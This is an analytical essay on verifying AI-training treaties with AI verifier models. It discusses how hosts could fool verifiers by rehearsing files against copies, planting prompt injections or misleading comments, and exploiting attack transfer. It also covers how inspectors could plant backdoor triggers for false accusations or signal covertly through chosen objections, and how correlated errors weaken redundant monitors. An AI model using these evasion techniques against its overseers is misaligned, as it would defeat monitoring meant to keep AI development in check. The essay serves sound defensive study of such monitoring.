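Suppose that the United States has built a verifier with eight billion weights to inspect a Chinese training run. The two states could proceed as follows:

1. China finishes the run. Devices on its network cables have already sent hashes of the traffic to the United States, as Cankaya proposes, and China now adds hashes of its code and of every other file the verifier will read.
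2. The United States brings the verifier, its training data and its code to a guarded room in a third country. Both sides hash every file and sign the list.
3. Chinese specialists examine the verifier for 20 working days on computers they have brought themselves. American guards search everyone who leaves but cannot see the screens.
4. The two sides meet for a week to discuss objections, and China demonstrates each fault with a test the Americans can repeat. If the United States changes anything, the procedure returns to step 2.
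5. Both sides sign a single hash for the approved version and destroy the storage in the examination computers.
6. In China, each side calculates the hash on its own equipment as the inspection machine loads the files. They run 100 practice files and check that the output probabilities match those from the guarded room.
7. They seal the machine. China enters the files, the machine checks them against the hashes from step 1, and the verdicts go out through the filter. The machine stays in China afterwards.

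Studying the verifier gains the host little in this inspection, because the host had to commit to its files before it saw the verifier's weights. It could still have planted deceptive text in the files before committing to them, after practising on open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were originally attacks on open models.

Rowstron thinks it isn't feasible to keep hidden instructions out of the files without weakening the audit. He relies on a signed record that would later prove the auditor had read them. In his design the host keeps that proof, so the United States would need a right to recheck the files with a newer verifier.

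The next inspection would be harder because the Chinese specialists would remember what they had learned, even if no copy left the room, and China could prepare the files of its next training run accordingly. The United States would therefore need a new verifier for each inspection, trained on different practice files. Fine-tuning one might take hours, but examining it would take another month.

The United States, as the inspector, might win approval for an honest model and then try to load one that returns "not compliant" whenever it reads about a technique of interest. If it swapped the weights, the hash on China's equipment would not match. It could instead tamper with the machine so that the machine loads the approved file but runs another. China can prevent most such tampering by supplying the hardware, but then the United States has to worry that China has swapped the model.

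Rerunning the files on a second machine, from a different supplier, would help both sides. The machine could process them inside the barrier with the approved weights and compare both the verdicts and the output probabilities. If someone had swapped in another model, its probabilities would almost certainly differ, even where its verdicts matched. A cheat could instead run the approved model on every file and change one verdict in 1,000. As with training, spot checks would probably miss that, so the states should rerun every file.

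These checks cannot help if the verifier was already rigged when it was approved. The United States could have trained the trigger for false accusations into the weights before delivery, and the contests give little reason to expect that Chinese specialists would find it in 20 days. China would then be protected only by the limit on what the United States may see after an accusation.

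## Publishing the verifier's weights

Twenty days may be too short to find a hidden trigger, but two states could allow far more time by publishing the verifier's weights. Anyone with a suitable computer could then study the model for years. The host could study it too, and might use what it learned to prepare files that disguise a violation.

### What outsiders could add

After a joint build, both states already have the weights, so publication would mainly help everyone else. Third states have an interest in whether the treaty works, and they could test the verifier without relying on either government's account of it. University researchers might try methods that no government examiner had considered. A state that planted a backdoor would risk having any of them find it, possibly with search tools invented after publication.

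A large and varied group of testers can find faults that automated tools miss. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested defences meant to stop language models from obeying hostile text, and held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, an automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants between them succeeded every time. Cankaya counts on such public testing because a cheat would then need a weakness the public had missed.

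Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works. Nasr and colleagues trace this to Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything except the key. A published neural network has no secret key, so a host that has the weights and the prompt can predict every verdict.

Publication also makes attestation more useful. A TEE can sign the hash of the file it has loaded, but outsiders can't learn how a model behaves from the hash of a secret file. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that running a verifier in a TEE in effect limits the parties to open models and open supporting software, because full attestation is otherwise impractical. They suggest a partial workaround, which they call a "soft guarantee", in which a public model examines the private components and reports whether they meet the user's concerns.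 In a treaty, however, whoever built the private components could practise getting them past the public model beforehand.

### Rehearsing until the files pass

A host with the weights can run its files through the verifier before an inspection, change whatever caused an accusation and try again, without anyone else seeing the failures. Because the states will have fixed the software and settings so that the same files always get the same verdict, a file that passes these tests will also pass the inspection.

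Studies of AI code reviewers give the closest evidence of how well rehearsal works. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) took 33 security flaws that developers had fixed in 20 real projects and tried to get each one past an AI reviewer again. Ready-made misleading descriptions failed and sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious. When the researchers could first revise a submission against a private copy of the review system, 32 of the 33 flaws got through.

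They did this without the reviewers' weights. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) used misleading comments to hide flaws from four AI detectors, also without the detectors' weights. The comments fooled every detector in more than 90 per cent of 125 cases, and one detector in all of them. This took little effort, as an open Qwen model with 27 billion weights wrote the comments and the procedure allowed about 60 queries to the detector per case. Two of the detectors were small specialised models and the others used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024, so a treaty verifier should be harder to fool. But the review systems that Alexopoulos and colleagues tested used the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

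Wu and Nita-Rotaru could read the detectors' explanations, and their success rate rose when they used this feedback. A treaty verifier that returns one word would give a host less feedback to use. Publishing the weights would remove that advantage, since the host could run its own copy of the model and read all of its reasoning.

Defences designed for language models have done badly against attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90 per cent, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks also broke all eight defences it examined. The developers had mostly tested against fixed lists of known attacks. Two states that approved a verifier because it withstood such a list would make the same mistake.

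Seeing the weights may help a host less than having unlimited private attempts to fool the verifier. For language models, Nasr and colleagues still consider attacks calculated from the weights unreliable, and generally recommend attacks that work with the text alone. That could change, because attacks calculated from the weights already work very well against image classifiers. For now, a host with a sealed copy of the verifier and no limit on queries would be almost as dangerous as one with the published weights.

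### Text in the files that addresses the verifier

The host can also plant instructions in its files, such as a comment that tells the verifier to ignore errors. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents will replace human reviewers, but concedes that no defence fully solves this problem and that human reviewers do not face it.

False claims can work as well as orders. Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models nearly 500 files, half of them with a known flaw, and varied what the prompt said about each file. When the prompt firmly stated that the flaw was absent, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate on the flawed files fell from 97 to 4 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 96 to 89 per cent. But with a neutral prompt, Opus 4.5 also flagged 88 per cent of the files in which developers had fixed the flaw. Some of those warnings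 may have been about other real defects, but a treaty verifier that flagged files this readily would accuse nearly every host, even if it resisted persuasion.

Rowstron relies on the signed record of the audit to make it risky for the host to plant instructions in its files. The host has already hashed the files, so it cannot adapt their text to the questions. If the host leaves a file out of the search results and the auditor later finds it, the auditor can end the session with an error. The inspector can also ask whether the files contain planted instructions.

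Rowstron admits that a host might still obtain a false pass, but the host would leave signed proof of what it had done. He thinks this is acceptable where the inspector can go to court. But no court could compel China or the United States to open its files, and the proof is useful only if somebody is suspicious enough to ask for it. Asking the auditor about planted instructions is also a weak check, because the answer comes from the model that the instructions are meant to control.

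Removing the host's commentary works better, at least for code. In the study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, removing the submitter's descriptions restored detection in every affected case. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that telling a detector to distrust comments gave limited protection. Having the detector analyse the code without comments in a separate step, or having a second model delete claims the code could not confirm, helped much more. They advise against removing every comment, because honest comments help detectors find flaws.

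A treaty verifier could use the same precautions on training code. These precautions would help little with a rule that a model's reasoning must be readable, because the verifier has to judge the reasoning text itself.

### What secrecy buys

The obvious response is to hide the verifier from the host, as Scher and Thiergart propose for their content classifier. They compare this to the ordinary problem of protecting proprietary software, and estimate that it would take one to two years. They also argue that the classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, since a serious violation would need many requests and one detection would have grave consequences. If the classifier caught 10 per cent of forbidden requests and the host made 50, the chance of at least one detection would be

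1 − 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.995.

This calculation holds only if the host doesn't know which requests will pass. A host with a copy of the classifier could test each request privately and send only those it permits. It could then make 5,000 requests as safely as 50. Keeping the weights secret is therefore much more valuable here than a single success rate would suggest, but the host has several ways to defeat that secrecy.

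The first obstacle to keeping the verifier's weights secret is that the classifier runs in the host's data centre. Scher and Thiergart expect to hide it with the security features of AI chips, but Cankaya would not trust those features between rival states. If the verifier runs on a sealed machine, the host will want to keep that machine after the inspection, when it may still contain the weights. Unless both sides trust the procedure for wiping it, the inspector should assume that the weights will stay secret for only one inspection.

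A host might also copy the verifier's behaviour by watching its verdicts. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) describes copying the safety filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in this way. The researchers trained their copy of ChatGPT's filter on one kind of hostile input and tested it on another. Given one input that the filter would block and one that it would allow, the copy could tell which was which 88 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on which kind it had trained on. A treaty host would see far fewer answers, because the cap on verdicts that protects its secrets also limits what it can learn about the verifier. A thousand yes-or-no verdicts would reveal at most 1,000 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a model from nothing but could help a host that already had a similar one.

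The host may well have a model similar to the verifier. If the inspector fine-tuned the verifier from Llama or Qwen, the host can download the same starting model and practise attacks on it. An attack prepared on one model that works on another is said to transfer. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, describe transfer between neural networks as typically high and consider it impractical to map every such risk. *NetGuise* (2026), which studies models that classify internet traffic, and *ARMOR* (2026), which studies image detectors, show that the effectiveness an attack loses in transfer varies widely. Nasr and colleagues provide a third comparison from MELON, a defence that relies partly on the attacker not knowing a hidden test.

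| Work | Success when the attacker knows the target | Success when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| NetGuise | 89 to 94% | 5.8 to 14.4% lower, against separately trained models of the same design |
| ARMOR | 100% | 39.6%, against a model of a different design |
| Nasr and colleagues, on MELON | 95% | 76% |

The middle row is the most encouraging for an inspector, and it suggests that a hidden verifier should differ in design from anything the host can download. For MELON, the share of attacks that fail drops by 19 points, from 24 to 5 per cent, once the attacker knows the defence. For a host that must not be caught even once, that is nearly a fivefold reduction in risk. None of these figures comes from a model that reads training logs, so they give only a rough idea of what to expect.

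Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much attackers gain from learning a much smaller secret than the weights, namely whether the target model has been hardened against attack. They used nine attacks and 181 image classifiers, some of them hardened by their makers. Attackers did better when their practice model and the target were both hardened or both not. Telling the attacker whether the target was hardened made the attack more effective in 11 of 18 comparisons, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven.

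Hardening itself had a far larger effect. On one set of small images, attacks prepared on ordinary models made other ordinary models wrong 77 per cent of the time on average, while attacks prepared on hardened models made other hardened models wrong only 19 to 21 per cent of the time. However, hardened models mislabelled about 12 per cent of unaltered images, twice as many as ordinary ones. If the same were true of treaty verifiers, an inspector would gain more from making the model harder to fool than from concealing how hard it was to fool. But the attacks in this study were invisible changes to pictures, and hardening language models has been much more difficult, as the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke show.

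### Committing the files before choosing the verifier

Having a state commit to its files early can prevent it from rehearsing directly against the verifier, without keeping the verifier's weights secret permanently. In the sample inspection, China hashed its files before seeing the American verifier. Scher and Thiergart describe a similar scheme, cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to its whole account at the start and reveals it in stages as talks progress.

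The order of events is crucial. Rowstron's host also commits to its files before the audit, but all parties can inspect the auditor's software beforehand, so the host can rehearse the audit before committing.

Suppose a Chinese training run broke the rule on readable reasoning, and China wants to add a misleading explanation to the records. Each version it writes has a one in 200 chance of getting past a given verifier.

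If the states publish the verifier in March and China commits to its files in June, China can try 1,000 versions at home. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

China submits a version that it has already seen pass, so its risk of detection is close to zero. If none passes, which is unlikely, China knows this before the inspection and can write another thousand.

Suppose instead that China commits to its files on 1 March and the two states choose the verifier on 2 March. China would then have one version, untested on this verifier. Without any practice, that version would pass one time in 200, but China will have practised on other models, so a better guess might be the 40 per cent pass rate in ARMOR's test on an unfamiliar design. The chance of detection would then be 60 per cent. Cheating is no longer worthwhile when the chance of detection times the penalty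 exceeds the gain, so the penalty would have to be only 1.7 times what China hopes to gain.

After 2 March the states could publish the verifier immediately. China could run its own files through it and discover that they will fail, but it could no longer change them. The United States gains no unfair advantage from choosing the model late, as long as it has seen only hashes. But it should not choose alone, because it could pick a model that reacts to a technique it wants to know about.

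Early commitment does not prevent several kinds of cheating. If China kept the violation out of the records, the verifier will not find it. If China had already planted a backdoor in every candidate verifier, it could put the trigger in the files without testing it first. A disguise that works on almost every model will probably work on the chosen one too. And a host that learns it is about to fail can still stall, leave the treaty or claim that a disk fault has damaged the files. The states would need a strict rule on corrections, because each replacement file would give the host another attempt, this time against a known verifier.

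### Drawing one verifier from several

The two states need a way to choose a verifier on 2 March. The method that takes the fewest resources is to agree on a training recipe in advance, draw a new random seed after the host has committed, and then fine-tune the verifier.

But a host that knows the recipe can run it with a hundred other seeds and practise on the resulting models. NetGuise tested a similar case, using separately trained models of the same design, and attacks still worked roughly 75 to 88 per cent of the time. At those rates, the penalty would have to be four to eight times the gain. The states would do better to vary the starting model and the practice files as well.

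Alternatively, they could approve ten different verifiers and draw one by lot. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so a disguise that fooled each verifier a tenth of the time would fool all ten more often than the once in ten billion tries expected if their mistakes were independent. *The End of Code Review* warns of shared blind spots when the same family of models both writes and reviews code, and Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested, even when they combined several. If all ten verifiers are public, a host can keep revising its files until they pass all ten, and the draw then adds nothing.

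Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much choosing a model at random could help the defender in their simpler setting. On the larger of their two image collections, the defender's best strategy was to use an ordinary model about 12 per cent of the time and a hardened one otherwise. This reduced the attacker's success by only 0.18 percentage points compared with announcing the choice. Choosing at random between very different verifiers might help more, but both states would have to vet every verifier, and the inspection would be only as good as the one chosen.

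### Publishing later and checking again

The states could release the verifier's weights to the public only after the inspection is over. Both would have signed a hash of the weights beforehand, so outsiders could confirm that they had the right ones. Outsiders could then look for backdoors and check whether an accusation was reasonable, at least on files that the host was willing to share. An inspector that planted a trigger for false accusations would risk exposure for years afterwards.

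Publishing the weights is less risky for the inspector than it first appears, because the host may have them anyway once it has the machine. No published proposal seems to work out the details of delayed release for a treaty verifier, including the length of the delay. A month might be enough if the host has already committed to everything the verifier will read. If the same verifier has to read new files every week, release would have to wait until that verifier was no longer in use.

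Stored evidence gives the inspector another chance, because a newer verifier could read a random sample of the hashed files that Cankaya would have the host keep. The host can practise on today's models but not on those of 2031, and it cannot alter its files once better ones appear. If each year's new verifier had an independent 30 per cent chance of seeing through a disguise, the chance that at least one would do so within five years would be

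1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent.

The true figure would be lower if the new models shared the old ones' weaknesses.

Storage should be affordable. A fleet that handles 17 billion requests a day, at about four kilobytes of text each, would produce roughly 25 petabytes a year, which is modest for a company with 200,000 AI chips. The states would have to agree that missing files count against the host, because otherwise a host might destroy incriminating files and claim they were lost by accident. Each re-examination would also use up some of the leakage budget and create another chance of falsely accusing an innocent host. With a false-accusation rate of 1 per cent a year, about one honest host in ten would be falsely accused at least once in a decade.

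Discovery might also come too late to matter. If a verifier in 2031 finds that a model trained in 2026 broke the rules, the host will have had five years to use that model and to help train others with it. The threat of eventual exposure deters a government most if it expects to still care about the treaty in 2031.

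## Running verifiers from both sides on the same evidence

Each state could bring its own verifier to the inspection instead of agreeing on a single one. The verifiers would read the same files inside the barrier, and no verdict would leave until the equipment had compared their answers. Neither state would have to trust the other's machine, and perhaps not the other's model either. But the states would need a rule for when the answers differ.

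### Three clusters in one sealed room

Cankaya's auditing environment applies this idea to hardware. Its three computer clusters, one each for the host, the inspector and a third party, should come from different supply chains and share as little code and design as possible, because a weakness common to all three would defeat the comparison.

Optical splitters send every cluster an identical copy of the inspector's request and the host's files, and each cluster runs the whole check separately. If the clusters' answers agree, both states see the verdict as it leaves.

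A check can end early. If the host cannot produce data that match a hash, the check fails outright. If the rerun does not reproduce the host's recorded output, the two states investigate, because the cause could be a false record or a technical fault. If the clusters disagree with one another, no verdict is released and the disagreement starts an investigation.

Any cluster can stop a release, so the third cluster is not a tie-breaker. To get a false "compliant", a host would have to corrupt the inspector's cluster and the third party's at the same time and make both produce the same answer. Cankaya cites N-Variant Systems, a software design that runs several versions of a program and withholds the output until they agree, so an attacker must find a single input that defeats every version. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft also compare the outputs of redundant computers, mostly to catch breakdowns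 rather than sabotage.

Some device has to send the files into the fibre before it splits to the three clusters, and whoever controls that device could give every cluster the same altered file. The hashes would expose a change to recorded data. To protect the screening software too, each cluster could refuse any program not signed by both states, a check that Cankaya considers simple enough for minimal hardware.

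### The same model on every cluster

The simplest arrangement is to load one agreed verifier onto all three clusters. If the states have standardized the arithmetic so that results match bit for bit, any mismatch means a fault or tampering.

But the copies share any flaw in the weights, as they do after a joint build. An inspector might find a false "compliant" more convincing when three countries' machines produce it, even though their agreement adds no information about the model.

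Cankaya asks for clusters that differ in hardware and software but produce identical outputs. Programs that compare hashes can meet both requirements, but two different language models can't be relied on to give identical judgments about whether a model's reasoning is readable. The design as written therefore suits a shared verifier better than separate verifiers from each side.

### A different model from each side

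Suppose the United States brings a verifier it trained itself and China brings one based on Qwen. If China has planted a backdoor in its own verifier, the trigger will probably have no effect on the American one, which can still report the violation. This defence only requires that the other model lack the backdoor. Nobody has to find it, so the defence is much easier than the searches that failed in the auditing contests.

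The protection is weaker if both verifiers were built from the same starting model, because they could share a backdoor. A host might also devise a disguise that fools both, since attacks developed on one model often work on another.

A verifier may be lenient towards its own side's models even if nobody intended it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine language models mark other models' answers to hard exam questions without an answer key (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Each tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model as 71 per cent correct and a large Llama model as 67 per cent correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. A Chinese verifier that reads the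 outputs of a Chinese model might show the same favouritism, which an inspector could easily mistake for a secret loyalty.

The states could also combine the two arrangements by running every model on every cluster. If the American model outputs "not compliant" on all three clusters, that is its real output. If it outputs that only on the American cluster, somebody has probably tampered with that cluster. But the host's cluster would then hold the American weights, so the host would have to commit to its files first.

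### Rules for combining the verdicts

Engineers who run two programs side by side usually have a safe fallback when the programs disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. This was safe because the crew could land without it. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red.

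A treaty has no safe default when verifiers disagree, because withholding the verdict helps a host that has cheated, and treating every disagreement as a violation punishes a host that hasn't. If each side builds one verifier and a third party builds another, the power each builder has depends heavily on the rule for combining the three verdicts.

| Rule | What the host's verifier can do alone | What the inspector's verifier can do alone | What the third party's verifier can do alone |
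|---|---|---|---|
| Accuse only if all three object | Block every accusation | Block accusations, but has no reason to | Block every accusation |
| Accuse if any one objects | Nothing useful to the host | Accuse at will | Accuse at will |
| Accuse if two of three object | Nothing | Nothing | Decide every case on which the two states' verifiers differ |
| Release agreed verdicts and investigate the rest | Turn any accusation into a dispute | Turn any file into a dispute | Turn any file into a dispute |

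If both verifiers must agree before an accusation is made, China can bring a program that always answers "compliant", and no accusation will ever be made. The inspection is then worth no more than one that uses only a verifier built by the host. If one verifier's objection is enough, the United States can build its verifier to accuse China whenever it wants, and the Chinese verifier can't prevent it.

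The last rule is Cankaya's, and it seems the best of the four because neither side can impose a verdict. But it puts most of the work into settling disputes, and it lets an inspector's verifier send messages by objecting, much as it could by failing deliberately. With ten objections at chosen places among 10,000 checks, it could send

log₂ C(10,000, 10) ≈ 111 bits,

where C(10,000, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten checks from 10,000. The host could prevent most of this by having the room report only the total number of disputes, which can carry at most about 13 bits. The equipment would then have to keep the list of disputed files inside the barrier and settle as many as possible there.

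### Two hundred disputes

Two honest verifiers will sometimes disagree about borderline files. If they disagree on 2 per cent of 10,000 checks, the states can expect 200 disputes even if the host has broken no rule.

These disputes could hide a real violation. Suppose that ten of the files record forbidden work, and that the American verifier flags all ten while the Chinese one clears them. The expected total rises from 200 to 210. But the number of honest disputes varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

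√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14,

so nobody would notice ten more. China could describe each of them as another borderline case, which is the attribution problem again. Cankaya points to the overconfident assessments of Iraq's weapons as a reason not to escalate on ambiguous evidence.

No published proposal seems to set out a full procedure for such disputes. One possibility is to settle them in stages:

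1. The clusters rerun both models on the disputed file, which rules out a faulty or rigged machine.
2. Each verifier marks the passages it relied on, and the other reads them and answers again.
3. The third party's verifier reads whatever is still in dispute and sorts it by how serious the violation would be.
4. A small panel of people reads a random sample inside the sealed room and may report only a verdict on each file.

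Random sampling answers much of the objection about cover. If 210 disputes reach the panel and it reads 60 of them at random, it has about a 97 per cent chance of reading at least one of the ten real violations. At four hours a file, three people could do this in two weeks. But they might not recognise a violation they read, and human auditors did badly at finding sabotage in research records. If the panel recognised only half of the violations it read, the chance of catching at least one would fall to about 79 per cent.

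The random draw also protects the host. The inspector could have its verifier object to a file just to get someone to read it. If the panel reads 60 of 210 disputes, any one such file has a 29 per cent chance of being read. The host will still worry about what the panel members remember, so it would probably insist on excluding the inspector's citizens from the panel.

The states should measure the normal rate of disagreement on practice files before the treaty starts. Cankaya calls for such tests to identify typical false alarms and their causes. If the normal rate were 2 per cent, for example, more than about 240 disputes in 10,000 checks would be a reason to examine the verifiers themselves. The direction of the disagreements also matters. If the Chinese verifier was the more lenient one in half of the disputes during practice but in 150 out of 200 during an inspection, the change would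 be very unlikely to be due to chance. The files might differ from the practice ones, but the inspector would have good reason to ask for a larger sample.

None of this would work for the routine monitoring Cankaya has in mind, which would screen millions of workloads each day. A disagreement rate of 2 per cent would produce 20,000 disputes for every million checks. The states would have to do most of the screening with exact programs and use the language models on a much smaller sample.

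### How often different verifiers make the same mistake

A dispute between the verifiers at least shows that something needs attention, but no dispute arises if both wrongly clear a file. The chance of this depends on whether their mistakes are independent.

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately by different people fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write, without discussing it, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. If the failures had been independent, those failure rates would have led two or more programs to fail together on about 127 of the million cases. Two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, and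 eight failed at once on two of them.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed. That angle can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the same case. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task and did not claim that running several versions is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained of inaccurate statements about their work.

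Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. Five coding systems produced 48 usable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometrical error, even when they were written in different languages by different companies' systems.

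Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two of them shared.

Language models that judge text are closer to a treaty verifier, and their errors overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. To estimate how many independent judges the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

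n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent ones.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The task itself may explain some of the errors, because the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Kohli found that the difficulty of the pairs explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Cleverer ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the shortfall, and on two other sets of questions the best single judge beat the panel.

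Studies of other tasks found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when they were unanimous, and that using a different model family, prompt or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, although the panel outperformed each of its members.

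*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even more strongly correlated errors in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. These correlations probably overstate the problem for a treaty, because an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

The states would want to bring their best models, but the best models may also make the most similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. This rate was higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure.

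For a treaty verifier that gives a yes-or-no answer, two wrong verdicts on the same file are always the same, so the important number is how often both models err together. If each verifier misses a fraction p of violations and the correlation between their misses is φ, the chance that both miss a violation is

p² + φp(1 − p).

The following table assumes that each verifier misses 10 per cent. It uses the correlations from *SynthAVE*, which were 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families.

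| Two verifiers | Correlation | Violations that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model twice | 1 | 10% |
| Two models from one family | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Models from different families | 0.34 | 4.1% |
| Fully independent models | 0 | 1% |

So a second verifier from another family is well worth having, because it would catch more than half of the violations the first one missed. It would still miss four times as many of them as an independent verifier would. These correlations come from ordinary mistakes about shopping data, and a host that designed its files to fool both models could get more violations past them.

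The two verifiers should share far fewer planted backdoors than honest errors, because China can't easily put its trigger into a model that the United States trained on its own. Nobody seems to have measured this for models built by rivals, and testing couldn't settle it completely, since a host needs only one rare case in which both verifiers fail. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence when failures must be extremely rare.

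### What a third party can contribute

A third party with the deciding vote would be an obvious target for bribery and threats. A host that controlled the third party's verifier could clear every violation under a two-out-of-three rule, but it would gain little under Cankaya's rule, because the inspector's verifier could still force a dispute. The states therefore have good reason to let a third party raise and sort disputes but not decide them.

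A neutral state's verifier may also be less independent than it appears. If the state fine-tuned Qwen, its verifier would probably share more errors with a Chinese verifier than with an American one, and its findings might favour China in disputes for that reason alone. Such a connection may not be public. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between a Google model and one from the company Writer, but found that the two gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. Before accepting a third verifier, the states could compare its errors with those of their own verifiers on practice files, and could ask for training records that they can reproduce.

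A neutral state could avoid most of these difficulties by not supplying a model. It could provide a cluster that runs both sides' verifiers, write practice files that neither side has seen, and send people to sit on the panel. These jobs require competent engineers and a government that both sides can tolerate, but not a leading AI company.

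## When one state is much stronger in AI than the other

Two states can have identical rights over a verifier and still get very different protection from them. Suppose the United States and China hold the same weights, spend the same 20 days examining them and run the same number of tests. If the American auditors have better AI models to help them, they may find a flaw that the Chinese auditors miss, or be able to plant one that the Chinese auditors cannot find. Current measurements put the United States ahead, though by differing amounts.

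### How large the gap is

Most published figures compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, whose weights are private. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

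The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reached a higher figure. After tests in five fields, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some were private, which made them hard for developers to train for. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public science test, the scores were 90 and 96.

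CAISI, an American agency, might like to report a large American lead, but *How far behind are open models* also suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It warns that tests can overstate the gap too, because outside companies that host open models for testers may run them badly. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 itself.

Three later measurements concern models from Z.ai, another Chinese company. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers only hacking. The newest figure, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and also covers only hacking.

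| Published in 2026 | Models tested | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, Epoch AI | Leading open models since January | General | 4 |
| May, CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| July, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| July, CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| July, AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| October, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

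None of these tests involved reading a training log to judge whether a state had kept a treaty. A lag measured in months can also hide a much larger gap on the hardest tasks. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most capable American models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On competition mathematics, by contrast, CAISI found GLM-5.2 roughly level with the American models.

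The true gap is also uncertain because CAISI's figure of eight months compares only publicly released models, while a state checking a verifier would use the best model it had, released or not. If American companies had unreleased models four months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies had none, the real gap would be 12 months. If only Chinese companies had such models, it would be four months. Each government may know what its own companies are holding back, but it can only guess what the other's are.

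### Planting a flaw and finding one

CAISI's scoring method gives a rough idea of what the gap could mean for an auditor. It rates a model's ability c and a task's difficulty d on the same scale, and takes the chance that the model succeeds to be

1 / (1 + 10^((d − c)/400)).

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. A task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time has a difficulty of 1,260, so DeepSeek V4 should complete it with probability

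1 / (1 + 10^(460/400)) ≈ 0.066.

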